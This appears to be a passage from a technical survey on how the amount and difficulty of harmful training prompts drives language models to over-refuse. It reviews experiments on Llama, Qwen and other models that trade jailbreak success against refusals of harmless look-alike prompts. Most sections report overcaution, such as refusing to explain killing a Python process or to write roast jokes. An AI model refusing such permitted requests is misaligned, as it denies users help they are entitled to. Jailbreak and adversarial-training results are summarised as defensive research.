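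López-Ávila and colleagues tried the second approach. They rewrote each harmful training prompt as a pair on the same topic, one still harmful and the other benign, and added these pairs to the data. On separate test pairs, refusals of the benign versions fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful versions fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Moving the threshold alone could not easily produce that result. In signal detection terms, these rates correspond to a rise in *d′* from about 1.8 to 2.9, so the model had become better at telling the two versions apart.

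## What happens when more harmful prompts are added to the training data?

Researchers can measure the effect of the harm weight directly by keeping the benign training data fixed, adding harmful prompts in steps, and testing after each step for both harmful answers and refusals of benign prompts. Two groups ran experiments like this in 2023. In both experiments, models trained on more safety data gave less harmful answers but refused more benign prompts that resembled harmful ones.

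### The first experiments

Meta reported its experiment in *Llama 2* (2023), a paper on its chat models of the same name. The researchers trained the pretrained model for two epochs on each of six data mixtures. Every mixture contained about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. The full pool made up a tenth of the data, so the harm weight ranged from 0 to about 0.11.

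Two reward models, which Meta had trained on human preferences, scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the least safe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, so by this measure the extra safety data did not make the answers less helpful.

The researchers noticed, however, that models trained on more safety data answered some questions more cautiously. They trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on responses to two sets of harmless prompts. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, false refusals rose from 0.006% to about 0.05% (from one prompt to eight). On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, they rose from 15% to 27%, or about 25 more prompts. The increase could not be seen in the average helpfulness score because eight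 refusals among roughly 16,000 ordinary prompts hardly change an average.

Meta's sample answers suggest that the model starts refusing different prompts at different doses of safety data. One user asked for jokes for a comedy roast. With 10% of the safety data, the model wrote a joke and added a reminder not to hurt anyone. With 25%, it refused first and then offered some tamer jokes, and with 50% it offered none. Another user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, and then invited her out for a slice. The model played along at every dose up to 50%, but at 100% it declined, saying such opinions were not appropriate in a professional setting. A falling threshold for refusal would produce this pattern, since it would reach the prompts that look most harmful first. But these are single answers that Meta picked as illustrations, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

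In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The harmful prompts came from a collection of questions that people had written to provoke bad answers from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe replies, most of which were refusals. The harm weight ranged from 0.005 to 0.1. The upper end was close to Meta's, although Meta had 50 times as much safety data.

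Adding just 100 safety examples made answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce harm substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples.

On 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, overcautious replies became more common as the safety data increased, and with 2,000 examples the model gave them to more than half of the prompts. Most of the safety gain came by the first thousand examples, but over-refusal kept growing after that. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites this work for a rule of thumb that refusals need to make up only about 5% of the training data to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

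The effect of adding harmful prompts depends on how they are phrased as well as how many there are. Bianchi and colleagues also trained models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than those trained on instructions.

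In both experiments, over-refusal rose at harm weights of about 0.1 or less, where benign examples outnumbered harmful ones by at least nine to one. As in the worked example, a model trained on few look-alikes can refuse them even at a low harm weight.

### Does model size matter?

Meta's next report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), compares models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on various mixtures of safety and helpfulness data. For each mixture, it plots the violation rate (how often the model broke a safety policy) against the false refusal rate. The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data to become about as safe as the 70B model, and keeping both of its error rates low was harder.

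Meta's explanation is that larger models are better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones (in signal detection terms, they have a higher *d′*). A mixture that suits a small model may therefore contain more safety data than a large model needs, and Meta used different mixtures for different model sizes.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, under the same safety training, models with greater capacity responded substantially better to permissible requests but were somewhat worse at refusing harmful ones.

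For Llama 3, Meta also added borderline prompts with helpful answers, and it used a higher proportion of them in the more difficult risk areas. It concluded that the quality of safety data matters more than the quantity. Outsiders can't check the size of these effects because the test prompts are internal to Meta.

### Higher doses and different answers

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested harm weights well above those tested in 2023. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples plus 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 harmful prompts, which gives harm weights from 0.25 to 2. They also varied the answers to the harmful prompts, using a stock refusal, an explanation of what was wrong with the request, or both.

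The table shows the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model refused. The rates are high partly because the judge model also counted answers with disclaimers as refusals.

| Model | Answers to harmful prompts | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal only | 52 | 68 | 76 | 84 |
| | Refusal and explanation | 61 | 63 | 64 | 65 |
| | Explanation only | 29 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
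| Mistral-7B | Refusal only | 44 | 52 | 57 | 59 |
| | Refusal and explanation | 51 | 52 | 53 | 57 |
| | Explanation only | 25 | 29 | 29 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Refusal only | 50 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| | Refusal and explanation | 56 | 66 | 57 | 58 |
| | Explanation only | 32 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal only | 69 | 72 | 76 | 80 |
| | Refusal and explanation | 63 | 61 | 64 | 66 |
| | Explanation only | 35 | 34 | 45 | 46 |

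With stock refusals alone, over-refusal rose by between 10 and 32 percentage points from the smallest dose to the largest. The models had very little room to become safer, since on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, they complied with at most 5% of prompts after 256 examples and at most 1% after 2,048.

When the answers contained both a refusal and an explanation, the largest amount of safety data raised the rates by only two to six percentage points, but they were already above 50% with the smallest amount. Kim and Kim did not report a run without safety data, so much of the rise may have happened within the first 256 examples.

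Models trained only on explanations refused fewer safe prompts at every amount of harmful data tested. But adding more harmful prompts still made some of them refuse safe prompts more often. Llama's refusal rate barely changed, while Qwen's rose by 11 points, as much as it did with stock refusals.

More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) reports on two chat models trained on school mathematics problems mixed with varying shares of safety examples. When the safety examples came from the BeaverTails dataset, a larger share made the models less safe. With another dataset, Aegis, a few examples cut the attack success rate sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. *DataRx* suggests this happened because the BeaverTails examples were noisy and the Aegis ones covered too narrow a range of harms. Safer versions of the models generally refused more of XSTest's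 safe prompts.

### Harm weight in reinforcement learning

Adding harmful prompts usually makes the training set larger, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of more training. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) avoids this problem by keeping the total at 2,000 prompts and varying the split between harmful and harmless ones. With only harmful prompts, the model quickly reached the maximum reward and its responses became very short. Mixing in harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, gave a better balance between safety and refusals. Models often mistake some of these harmless prompts for harmful ones, so the improvement may not come from the ratio alone.

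The safety part of Beam's reinforcement learning made up 5% of the whole training mixture and had five harmful tasks for every harmless one. During this stage, the model's score for refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and its score for complying with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The next training stage partly reversed both changes, lowering the refusal score by 4.4% and raising the compliance score by 9.9%. The developers saw the same back-and-forth in repeated training iterations. They do not report a run with a different ratio, so it's unclear how much of the shift came from the five-to-one mix.

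The influence of harmful prompts can also change during a training run while the data stay the same. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a small reasoning model that received two rewards on harmful prompts, one for reasoning that contained nothing harmful and one for a safe final answer. The final answers stopped getting safer early in training, but the reward for harmless reasoning kept changing the model. A single limit on how far the model could move from its starting point covered both harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful prompts continued to dominate the training, and over-refusal got worse.

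### Lowering the weight

If extra harm weight causes over-refusal, reducing it should help. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tried this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety. They trained it on 200 harmful prompts, 200 plain benign prompts and 100 look-alikes with helpful answers. They multiplied the loss on the harmful prompts by 1, 0.75 or 0.5 and changed nothing else. The formula in the previous section gives harm weights of 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33 for these settings.

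The table gives the percentage of look-alikes the model answered and the percentage of harmful prompts it handled safely. The last row combines four sets of harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' study.

| Test | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 0.75 | Multiplier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, answered | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| OR-Bench-Hard, answered | 66.0 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| PHTest, answered | 91.0 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
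| OKTest, answered | 92.3 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| CoCoNot, answered | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| JailbreakBench, handled safely | 96 | 91 | 86 |
| Safety-Tuned LLaMAs sets, handled safely | 97.9 | 93.6 | 87.8 |

Halving the multiplier raised compliance by about two points on average across the five benign tests, but did not raise it on XSTest. It lowered the score on each safety test by about ten points. On the combined set of 516 harmful prompts, the number of unsafe responses rose from 11 to 63.

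This is a much worse trade-off than in the worked example, where the same reduction in harm weight would let through about one more harmful prompt in every hundred and prevent five or six mistaken refusals of look-alikes. A likely reason is that the example's training data contained no look-alikes, while a fifth of Chen and colleagues' prompts were look-alikes. Their model had already learned to answer most such prompts, so there were fewer mistaken refusals for a lower harm weight to remove.

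The scores before this fine-tuning support that explanation. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally answered 26.5% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Fine-tuning on the 500 prompts at full harm weight raised this to 66.0%, and halving the multiplier added only 2.5 points more. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harmful examples provide safety training the model needs. Their method keeps the weight of those examples the same and changes how the model learns from the look-alikes.

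### Quantity, missing look-alikes or repeated refusals?

Over-refusal rises fairly consistently in these experiments as harmful prompts are added, but most of them don't identify the cause. In the 2023 experiments, each new batch of safety data gave the model more training on refusals and more repetitions of similar refusal text. It also reduced the share of harmless look-alike prompts with helpful answers, if the data included any. Any of these changes could have caused the rise.

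Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few examples like those in XSTest. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this idea. Models trained on harmful prompts and about 22,000 general Alpaca examples still refused many benign prompts. Replacing the Alpaca examples with 248 benign ones, built from the words and topics in the harmful training prompts, gave a much better balance between safety and over-refusal. The number of benign examples therefore matters less than how closely they resemble the harmful ones.

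Kim and Kim kept the harmful prompts the same but changed the answers, and their results show that the refusal text matters too. Chen and colleagues' test best isolates the effect of the weight, since a multiplier changes neither the prompts nor the answers. But they ran it only on data that included look-alikes, so it doesn't show how much a lower weight would help on data without them.

Separating these causes would require an experiment that independently varies the harm weight, the number of look-alikes and the wording of the refusals. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports a partial version, which tested combinations of 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples aimed at over-refusal. The best balance came with 1,200 of each. That ratio may not carry over to other models or datasets, and the experiment did not vary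 the wording of the refusals.

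## What happens when training concentrates on the hardest harmful prompts?

Hard-example mining trains a model on the harmful prompts it still answers harmfully. In the worked example, these prompts have the lowest danger scores and lie closest to the benign look-alikes. Training on them should therefore block more attacks but also cause more mistaken refusals.

The experiment by Gupta and colleagues tests this most directly. Both effects appeared clearly only when the training data also contained benign prompts. Without them, over-refusal rose so sharply that the choice of harmful prompts made little difference.

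### How the experiment chose its prompts

Gupta and colleagues tested two of Meta's chat models, Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how difficult each of 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts was for each model by sampling 64 replies and calculating the share that at least two of three safety classifiers judged harmful. The same prompt can therefore be hard for one model and easy for another.

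Only prompts with a score above 0 and below 1 entered the training pool. A prompt that scores 0 never draws a harmful reply, so there is no failure to correct, and a prompt that scores 1 always draws one, so there is no safe reply to train on. This filter left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. For each prompt, the researchers picked one of the model's own harmless replies at random and used it in every training set that included the prompt, so the sets don't differ in their answers to the same prompt.

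Much of the pool was easy for the 8B model, which gave harmful replies less than 10% of the time on about 52% of its prompts and at least 80% of the time on only 5%. In the easier half, 39% of prompts had drawn just one harmful reply in 64. The researchers therefore compared the models at the point where each had trained on half of its pool.

They built five training sets:

| Training set | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
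|---|---|---|
| Control | None | Plain benign prompts |
| Hard | The hardest half of the pool | None |
| Random | A random half of the pool | None |
| Hard-Mixed | The same as in Hard | One contrast prompt per harmful prompt |
| Random-Mixed | The same as in Random | The same contrast prompts as in Hard-Mixed |

The contrast prompts are harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Their training answers were also the model's own replies, after a classifier removed the refusals. Hard-Mixed presents the harmful prompts in the same order as Hard, so comparing the two shows the effect of adding the contrast prompts.

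The next table gives the results as percentages. The jailbreaks and the jailbreak-style benign prompts come from WildJailbreak's test data, and the plain benign prompts come from another dataset, WildGuardMix.

| Model | Training set | Successful jailbreaks | Jailbreak-style benign prompts refused | Plain benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| | Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
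| | Hard | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| | Random | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| | Hard-Mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| | Random-Mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| | Control | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| | Hard | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| | Random | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| | Hard-Mixed | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| | Random-Mixed | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

### Training without benign prompts

Training on the hardest half of the pool nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks, but it also made both models refuse most harmless prompts written in the same style. Both effects were larger on the smaller model. Refusals rose similarly on a second set of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, from WildGuardMix, going from 20.2% to 80.4% on the 8B model and from 21.8% to 94.1% on the 3B model.

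The control run tests whether fine-tuning of any kind would have raised refusals. Training on plain benign prompts raised refusals of WildJailbreak's jailbreak-style prompts by 10 percentage points on the 8B model and by 3 on the 3B model. Training on the hardest half of the harmful prompts raised them by 61 points on the 8B model and by 76 on the 3B model, so most of the increase came from the harmful data.

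The difficulty of the harmful prompts explains little of the damage in these runs. The 8B model refused 83.8% of 210 prompts after training on the hardest half and 78.6% after training on a random half, a difference of 11 prompts. The 3B model refused slightly more often after training on the random half. On plain benign prompts, the random half did more damage to the 8B model and the hardest half did more to the 3B model. Both halves lacked benign prompts, so nothing in the training data penalized a needless refusal.

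The two halves in this comparison overlap, since a random half of the pool includes about half of the hardest prompts. Based on the published distribution of scores, the average difficulty for the 8B model was roughly 38% in the hardest half and 21% in a random half. A set of only easy prompts might have done less damage. Any effect of difficulty would also be hard to see because almost no attacks succeeded and all but a few jailbreak-style benign prompts were refused.

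The rise in refusals also looks too large to come from a lower refusal threshold alone. If every safe reply to a jailbreak is counted as a refusal, the original 8B model has a *d′* of about 2.0 between jailbreaks and harmless prompts in the same style. Had *d′* stayed the same, lowering the threshold enough to cut attack success to 2.1% would have made the model refuse about 53% of the harmless prompts. It actually refused 83.8%, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.0 and suggests that the model also got worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The 3B model's *d′* fell from about 1.9 to 1.0. These figures probably overstate the decline, because the original models may have given some safe replies that were not refusals.

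### Training with contrast prompts

Adding one contrast prompt for each harmful prompt reversed much of the over-refusal. On the 8B model, refusals of jailbreak-style benign prompts fell from 83.8% to 49.0% with the hardest half of the harmful prompts and from 78.6% to 30.0% with a random half. Attack success rose by 3.0 and 4.8 points, respectively. Refusals of plain benign prompts fell by more than half on both models, even though the added prompts were all in the style of jailbreaks.

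When the data included contrast prompts, the 3B and 8B models blocked more attacks but refused more harmless requests after training on the hardest half of the harmful prompts than after training on a random half. The 8B model refused 103 of the 210 jailbreak-style benign prompts with the hardest half, compared with 63 with the random half. Attacks on it succeeded 5.1% of the time with the hardest half and 7.9% with the random half.

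Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push a model towards aggressive refusal, while a broader selection teaches it to make finer distinctions. A difference in effective harm weight could also explain the result. If a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt with probability *h*, the loss on the choice between a safe and a harmful reply is −ln(1 − *h*). Its slope with respect to the log-odds of a safe reply is

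$$\frac{d}{ds}\big[-\ln(1-h)\big] = -h, \qquad s = \ln\frac{1-h}{h}$$

The initial push towards a safe reply is therefore proportional to the prompt's difficulty. On the estimates above, it averages 0.38 for the hardest half of the prompts, almost twice the 0.21 for a random half.

The same reasoning applies to the contrast prompts, where the push towards answering is proportional to how often the model refuses. The 8B model refused these prompts 17.5% of the time, but the researchers discarded the roughly 9% of prompts that it refused in all four sampled replies. It refused the remaining prompts only about 10% of the time. At the start of training, the push towards safe replies was therefore about four times as strong as the push towards answering in Hard-Mixed and about twice as strong in Random-Mixed, although both sets have a nominal harm weight of 1.

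This calculation is rough because it ignores the wording of the answers and describes only the start of training. But it points to an asymmetry in the experiment, since Hard-Mixed concentrated on the harmful prompts that were hardest for the model, while the filter removed the benign prompts that the model was most likely to refuse. Some researchers have instead searched for hard prompts, both harmful and benign.

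### The price of choosing harder prompts

Dividing the extra refusals by the drop in attack success gives an exchange rate for choosing the hardest half over a random half. With contrast prompts in the data, the rate on the 8B model is

$$\frac{49.0 - 30.0}{7.9 - 5.1} \approx 6.8$$

Benign refusal therefore rose by about 7 points for each point that attack success fell. On the 3B model, it rose by about 4. On the WildGuardMix tests, the ratios were higher, at 7.6 for the 8B model and 9.0 for the 3B model. Attack success fell by only a few points, so small changes in it would alter these ratios considerably.

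Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful the blocked answers are and how often each kind of prompt occurs. If the 8B model received equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts in the same style, training on the hardest half would be the better choice only if one harmful answer were worse than about seven needless refusals. If the harmless prompts were ten times as common, one harmful answer would have to be worse than about 68.

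Adding contrast prompts gave a better trade-off between benign refusals and attack success in most cases. Adding them to the hardest half of the harmful prompts reduced benign refusals by about 12 points for each point of extra attack success on the 8B model, and by about 10 on the 3B model. With a random half, the corresponding reductions were about 10 points on the 8B model and 7 on the 3B model.

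On WildGuardMix, the 8B model's attack success rate was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after training on Hard-Mixed and 4.4% after Random-Mixed. These figures do not support Gupta and colleagues' statement that attack success stayed well below the original level on all three of their safety tests after mixed training. Refusals of jailbreak-style benign prompts rose from 20.2% to 51.2% with Hard-Mixed and to 39.8% with Random-Mixed. Both mixed sets look somewhat better when compared with a control run of the same length, which had an attack success rate of 5.0%.

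The experiment's design limits how far its results generalize. Both models belong to the Llama 3 family, and the researchers trained each version with a single random seed. They trained only small sets of added parameters, called adapters, in part of each model and left the original parameters unchanged. Full fine-tuning might have a different effect.

The hard sets also began with the hardest prompts, while the learning rate declined over the run. After a brief warm-up, the hardest prompts therefore produced the largest parameter updates, whereas difficulty was unrelated to update size in the random sets. The comparison between hard and random prompts reflects order as well as difficulty. Shuffling the hard prompts would have separated the two effects.

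### Giving less weight to harmful prompts near the boundary

If the harmful prompts nearest the look-alikes cause the most collateral refusals, a developer could give them less weight. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, with a method called MOSR. It adjusts a defence that changes a model's internal representations. One loss pushes the representations of harmful prompts with harmful answers away from their original values, and a second keeps those of safe refusals and ordinary conversations close to theirs.

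The original defence treats all harmful examples equally. MOSR first averages the representations of 1,000 look-alikes from OR-Bench. It then measures the cosine similarity $s_i$ between this average and each harmful example, on a scale from −1 to 1. The weight of example *i* in a batch is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}$$

Harmful examples that resemble look-alikes more closely get lower weights. Lowering the temperature *T* makes the weights more unequal.

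The table shows the effect of the weighting without the full method's other changes. The first two result columns are attack success rates, and the other three are refusal rates on benign prompts, all in percent.

| Model | Weights | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | PHTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Equal | 6.4 | 11.7 | 17.7 | 74.7 | 47.4 |
| | By similarity | 12.9 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 54.6 | 31.4 |
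| Mistral-7B | Equal | 4.2 | 11.3 | 19.3 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| | By similarity | 9.6 | 26.3 | 13.3 | 30.4 | 22.3 |

The average refusal rate across the three benign tests fell by about 14 points on both models, while average attack success rose by about 2 points on Llama and 10 points on Mistral. This looks like a better trade than reducing the weight of all harmful prompts equally. When Chen and colleagues halved that weight, compliance on OR-Bench-Hard rose by less than 3 points, while the safety score on JailbreakBench fell by 10 points. But they used a different model and loss, and their training data already included harmless look-alikes with helpful answers.

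It's also unclear whether MOSR's results come from targeting the prompts near the boundary. The weights in each batch add up to 1, and the published formula also divides the weighted loss by the number of examples. With the paper's batch size of four, this shrinks the loss on harmful examples to roughly a quarter of its usual size. Some of the drop in refusals could therefore come from giving harmful examples less weight overall. The paper has no comparison that reduces their total weight by the same amount but weights them equally.

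The targeting was also mild. The results above use a temperature of 2 for Llama, which limits the largest weight in a batch to 2.7 times the smallest, and 4 for Mistral, which limits it to 1.6 times. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which makes the weights much more unequal, Llama refused 78.1% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, more than with equal weights. Across the five temperatures they tried, neither model's refusal rate rose or fell steadily.

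The full method also trains the model to refuse after the opening words of a harmful answer. In the first version of the paper, it reduced Llama-3-8B's average attack success from 18.0% in the original model to 8.2%, and average benign refusals from 45.3% to 26.3%. In a later test on Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell only from 18.1% to 17.1%, so the safety gain may not carry over to other models.

### Repeated rounds of adversarial training

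Adversarial training repeats hard-example mining in rounds. Developers search for prompts that make the current model give harmful answers, train on them, then repeat the search on the new version. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) measured how this affects the model's responses to benign prompts.

The ASD method trains a model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it would to the plain version, which it usually refuses. Only replies that a classifier judges harmful contribute to this part of the loss, so training concentrates on fewer and fewer cases as the model improves. For Qwen2.5-14B, the first training pool contained 5,784 successful attacks based on 99 harmful requests, and the last reported pool contained 11 attacks based on nine requests.

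A second part of the loss, the benign anchor, keeps the model's replies to harmless prompts close to those it gave at the start of the round. The anchor used ordinary conversation prompts for Qwen, while half of the anchor prompts for Llama-3-8B were harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from FalseReject and PHTest.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared ASD with three published defences. Distributional adversarial training (DAT), from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), trains on a more varied set of harmful prompts. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's internal activations instead of the prompts. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal representations associated with harmful answers.

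The table counts a harmful request as broken if any of five attack methods succeeded on any attempt, so its figures are much higher than single-attempt success rates. The last column is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Defence | Harmful requests broken (%) | Safe prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100 | 84.0 |
| | DAT | 44 | 50.0 |
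| | ASD | 14 | 31.2 |
| | DAT, then ASD | 1 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 100 | 80.0 |
| | Circuit breakers | 98 | 79.2 |
| | LAT | 96 | 52.8 |
| | DAT | 47 | 42.4 |
| | ASD | 8 | 44.0 |

Every defence that protected more than half of the harmful requests reduced compliance with safe prompts by at least 34 points. Circuit breakers left compliance almost unchanged but protected only 2% of harmful requests. The trade-off still depended on the method. On Llama, ASD protected 92% of harmful requests, compared with 53% for DAT, and had slightly higher compliance, while LAT reduced compliance by 27 points and protected only 4%.

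The benign anchor greatly reduced over-refusal. After one round of ASD, Llama answered 75.6% of the safe prompts when the anchor contained only ordinary conversation prompts, and none without the anchor. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same attacks, using the model's own replies to the plain requests as training answers. After one round, the model answered 40.4% of the safe prompts with an anchor and 1.2% without one.

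Ordinary benign prompts did not prevent over-refusal when training continued. After three rounds of supervised fine-tuning with the anchor, no attack succeeded on the harmful requests used in training, but the model answered only 3.6% of the safe prompts. With ASD, Qwen's compliance fell from 84.0% to 25.6% over three rounds. By the fifth round, it had risen slightly to 31.2% while the share of broken requests had fallen from 22% to 14%, so over-refusal and vulnerability to attacks didn't always move in opposite directions.

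Qwen's mistakes after ASD suggest that it had become sensitive to particular words. Its refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% on prompts with homonyms, such as "kill" in a harmless sense, and from 0% to 92% on requests for definitions. Many of these refusals were indirect. In one reply, the model called terminating a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing it. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%, so the problem would not have shown up on that test.

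These comparisons rest on one training run per configuration. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used results on the test requests to choose which Llama version to report. They picked round seven, when attacks succeeded on 8% of the requests, the lowest rate among the rounds they fully tested. By round ten, the rate was 16%, while compliance with safe prompts had hardly changed. The 8% figure therefore probably makes ASD look somewhat safer on Llama than it would be on new requests.

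## Why does refusal spread to harmless prompts that look harmful?

A model processes harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes with many of the same parameters, so training it to refuse the harmful ones easily makes it refuse the look-alikes too. Researchers have offered several explanations for this overlap, and each suggests a different remedy.

### How one training step changes another answer

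Refusal can spread to harmless prompts through the words they share with harmful ones. Suppose a toy model gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a prompt, and is more likely to refuse when the total is high. One training step towards refusing "How do I kill a person?" raises the weights of its six words by equal amounts. "How do I kill a Python process?" contains five of those words, so its total rises five sixths as much, even though it was not in the training data. "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" shares only the word "a", so its total rises one sixth as much.

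A language model has billions of parameters instead of a few word weights, but the calculation is similar. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and a training step moves the parameters a short distance against it. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss for refusing a harmful prompt *x*, *g′* the gradient of the loss for refusing another prompt *x′*, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After one step on *x*,

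$$\Delta \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x') \approx \eta\,\langle g', g\rangle = \eta \sum_j g'_j\, g_j$$

The inner product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is large and positive, a training step toward refusing *x* also makes the model much more likely to refuse *x′*, and if it is near zero, the step hardly changes that likelihood.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) breaks the effect that training on one prompt, *x*, has on the model's response to another, *x′*, into three parts. The first depends on the model's current predictions for *x′*, the second on the similarity between the two prompts, and the third on the model's remaining error on *x*. This error is largest on harmful prompts that the model still answers, so training on those prompts tends to affect responses to other prompts most, which fits the results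 of hard-example mining.

The inner product also has a simple form within a single layer. If a layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix of weights, the gradient for that matrix combines *h* with an error signal δ, which describes how the layer's output should change. For two prompts, at one token each, the inner product is

$$\langle g', g\rangle = (\delta' \cdot \delta)\,(h' \cdot h)$$

Two prompts therefore influence each other strongly through a layer when their internal representations *h* are similar and they call for similar corrections δ. Harmless prompts that look harmful could have representations similar to those of harmful prompts, and repetitive refusals could make the corrections similar.

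### Similarity that lasts throughout training

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured this influence during safety fine-tuning. The researchers trained three base models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe replies, a harm weight of 0.05. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they followed the probability of refusal for three prompts:

- "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" (harmful)
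- "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" (a look-alike)
- "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms." (plain benign)

The refusal probabilities for the first two prompts rose and fell together. Even the hurricane prompt reached a refusal probability of about 10% in early and mid-training, although it changed only slightly in two larger models.

A larger test on the same small model gave a similar result to the three-prompt illustration. Average refusal probability rose sharply for 300 harmful prompts, 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, and 300 general prompts.

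The researchers then estimated gradient similarity among 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 general prompts. They considered only the first token of the answer, because it largely determines whether a model refuses. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes started high and stayed roughly constant. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to refuse, but it did not make the two kinds of prompt influence each other less.

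This measure has no sign, so it shows how strongly one prompt influences another but not whether the influence makes refusal more or less likely. The refusal probabilities show which. Together, the results support the claim that refusal spreads through similarity, but the paper reports averages over groups of prompts. A closer test would check whether the look-alikes with the highest similarity are the ones the model later refuses.

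### Separating the prompts before safety training

To reduce the similarity, the paper's method, DCR (Discernment via Contrastive Refinement), adds a short training stage before safety fine-tuning. This stage uses 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, and its main loss compares the model's internal representations instead of its answers.

The loss is based on the cosine similarity between two prompts' representations at a middle layer. It pulls two prompts of the same kind together if their similarity is below 0.75, and pushes a harmful prompt and a harmless look-alike apart if theirs is above 0.25. Pairs furthest from these targets get the most weight. Later layers stay frozen. This stage takes less than a minute and comes before ordinary safety fine-tuning.

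The table compares DCR with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with a version that adds XSTest look-alikes, paired with helpful answers, to the fine-tuning data. It omits XSTest results because two of the methods use those prompts for training. The first four result columns give the percentage of benign prompts answered, and the last gives the percentage of harmful prompts handled safely.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench-Hard | CoCoNot | OKTest | PHTest | Safety |
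|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72 | 88 | 75 | 75 | 72 |
| | Look-alikes added | 69 | 90 | 76 | 75 | 77 |
| | DCR | 83 | 98 | 86 | 86 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34 | 87 | 87 | 80 | 95 |
| | Look-alikes added | 53 | 89 | 85 | 83 | 95 |
| | DCR | 71 | 96 | 94 | 91 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 59 | 94 | 89 | 85 | 93 |
| | Look-alikes added | 59 | 96 | 87 | 85 | 91 |
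| | DCR | 85 | 99 | 92 | 90 | 91 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, DCR more than doubled compliance on OR-Bench-Hard while keeping safety nearly the same. Adding the look-alikes to the fine-tuning data produced about half that gain on this model and no gain on Llama-3-8B. The comparison slightly favours DCR because its extra stage used 500 additional harmful prompts.

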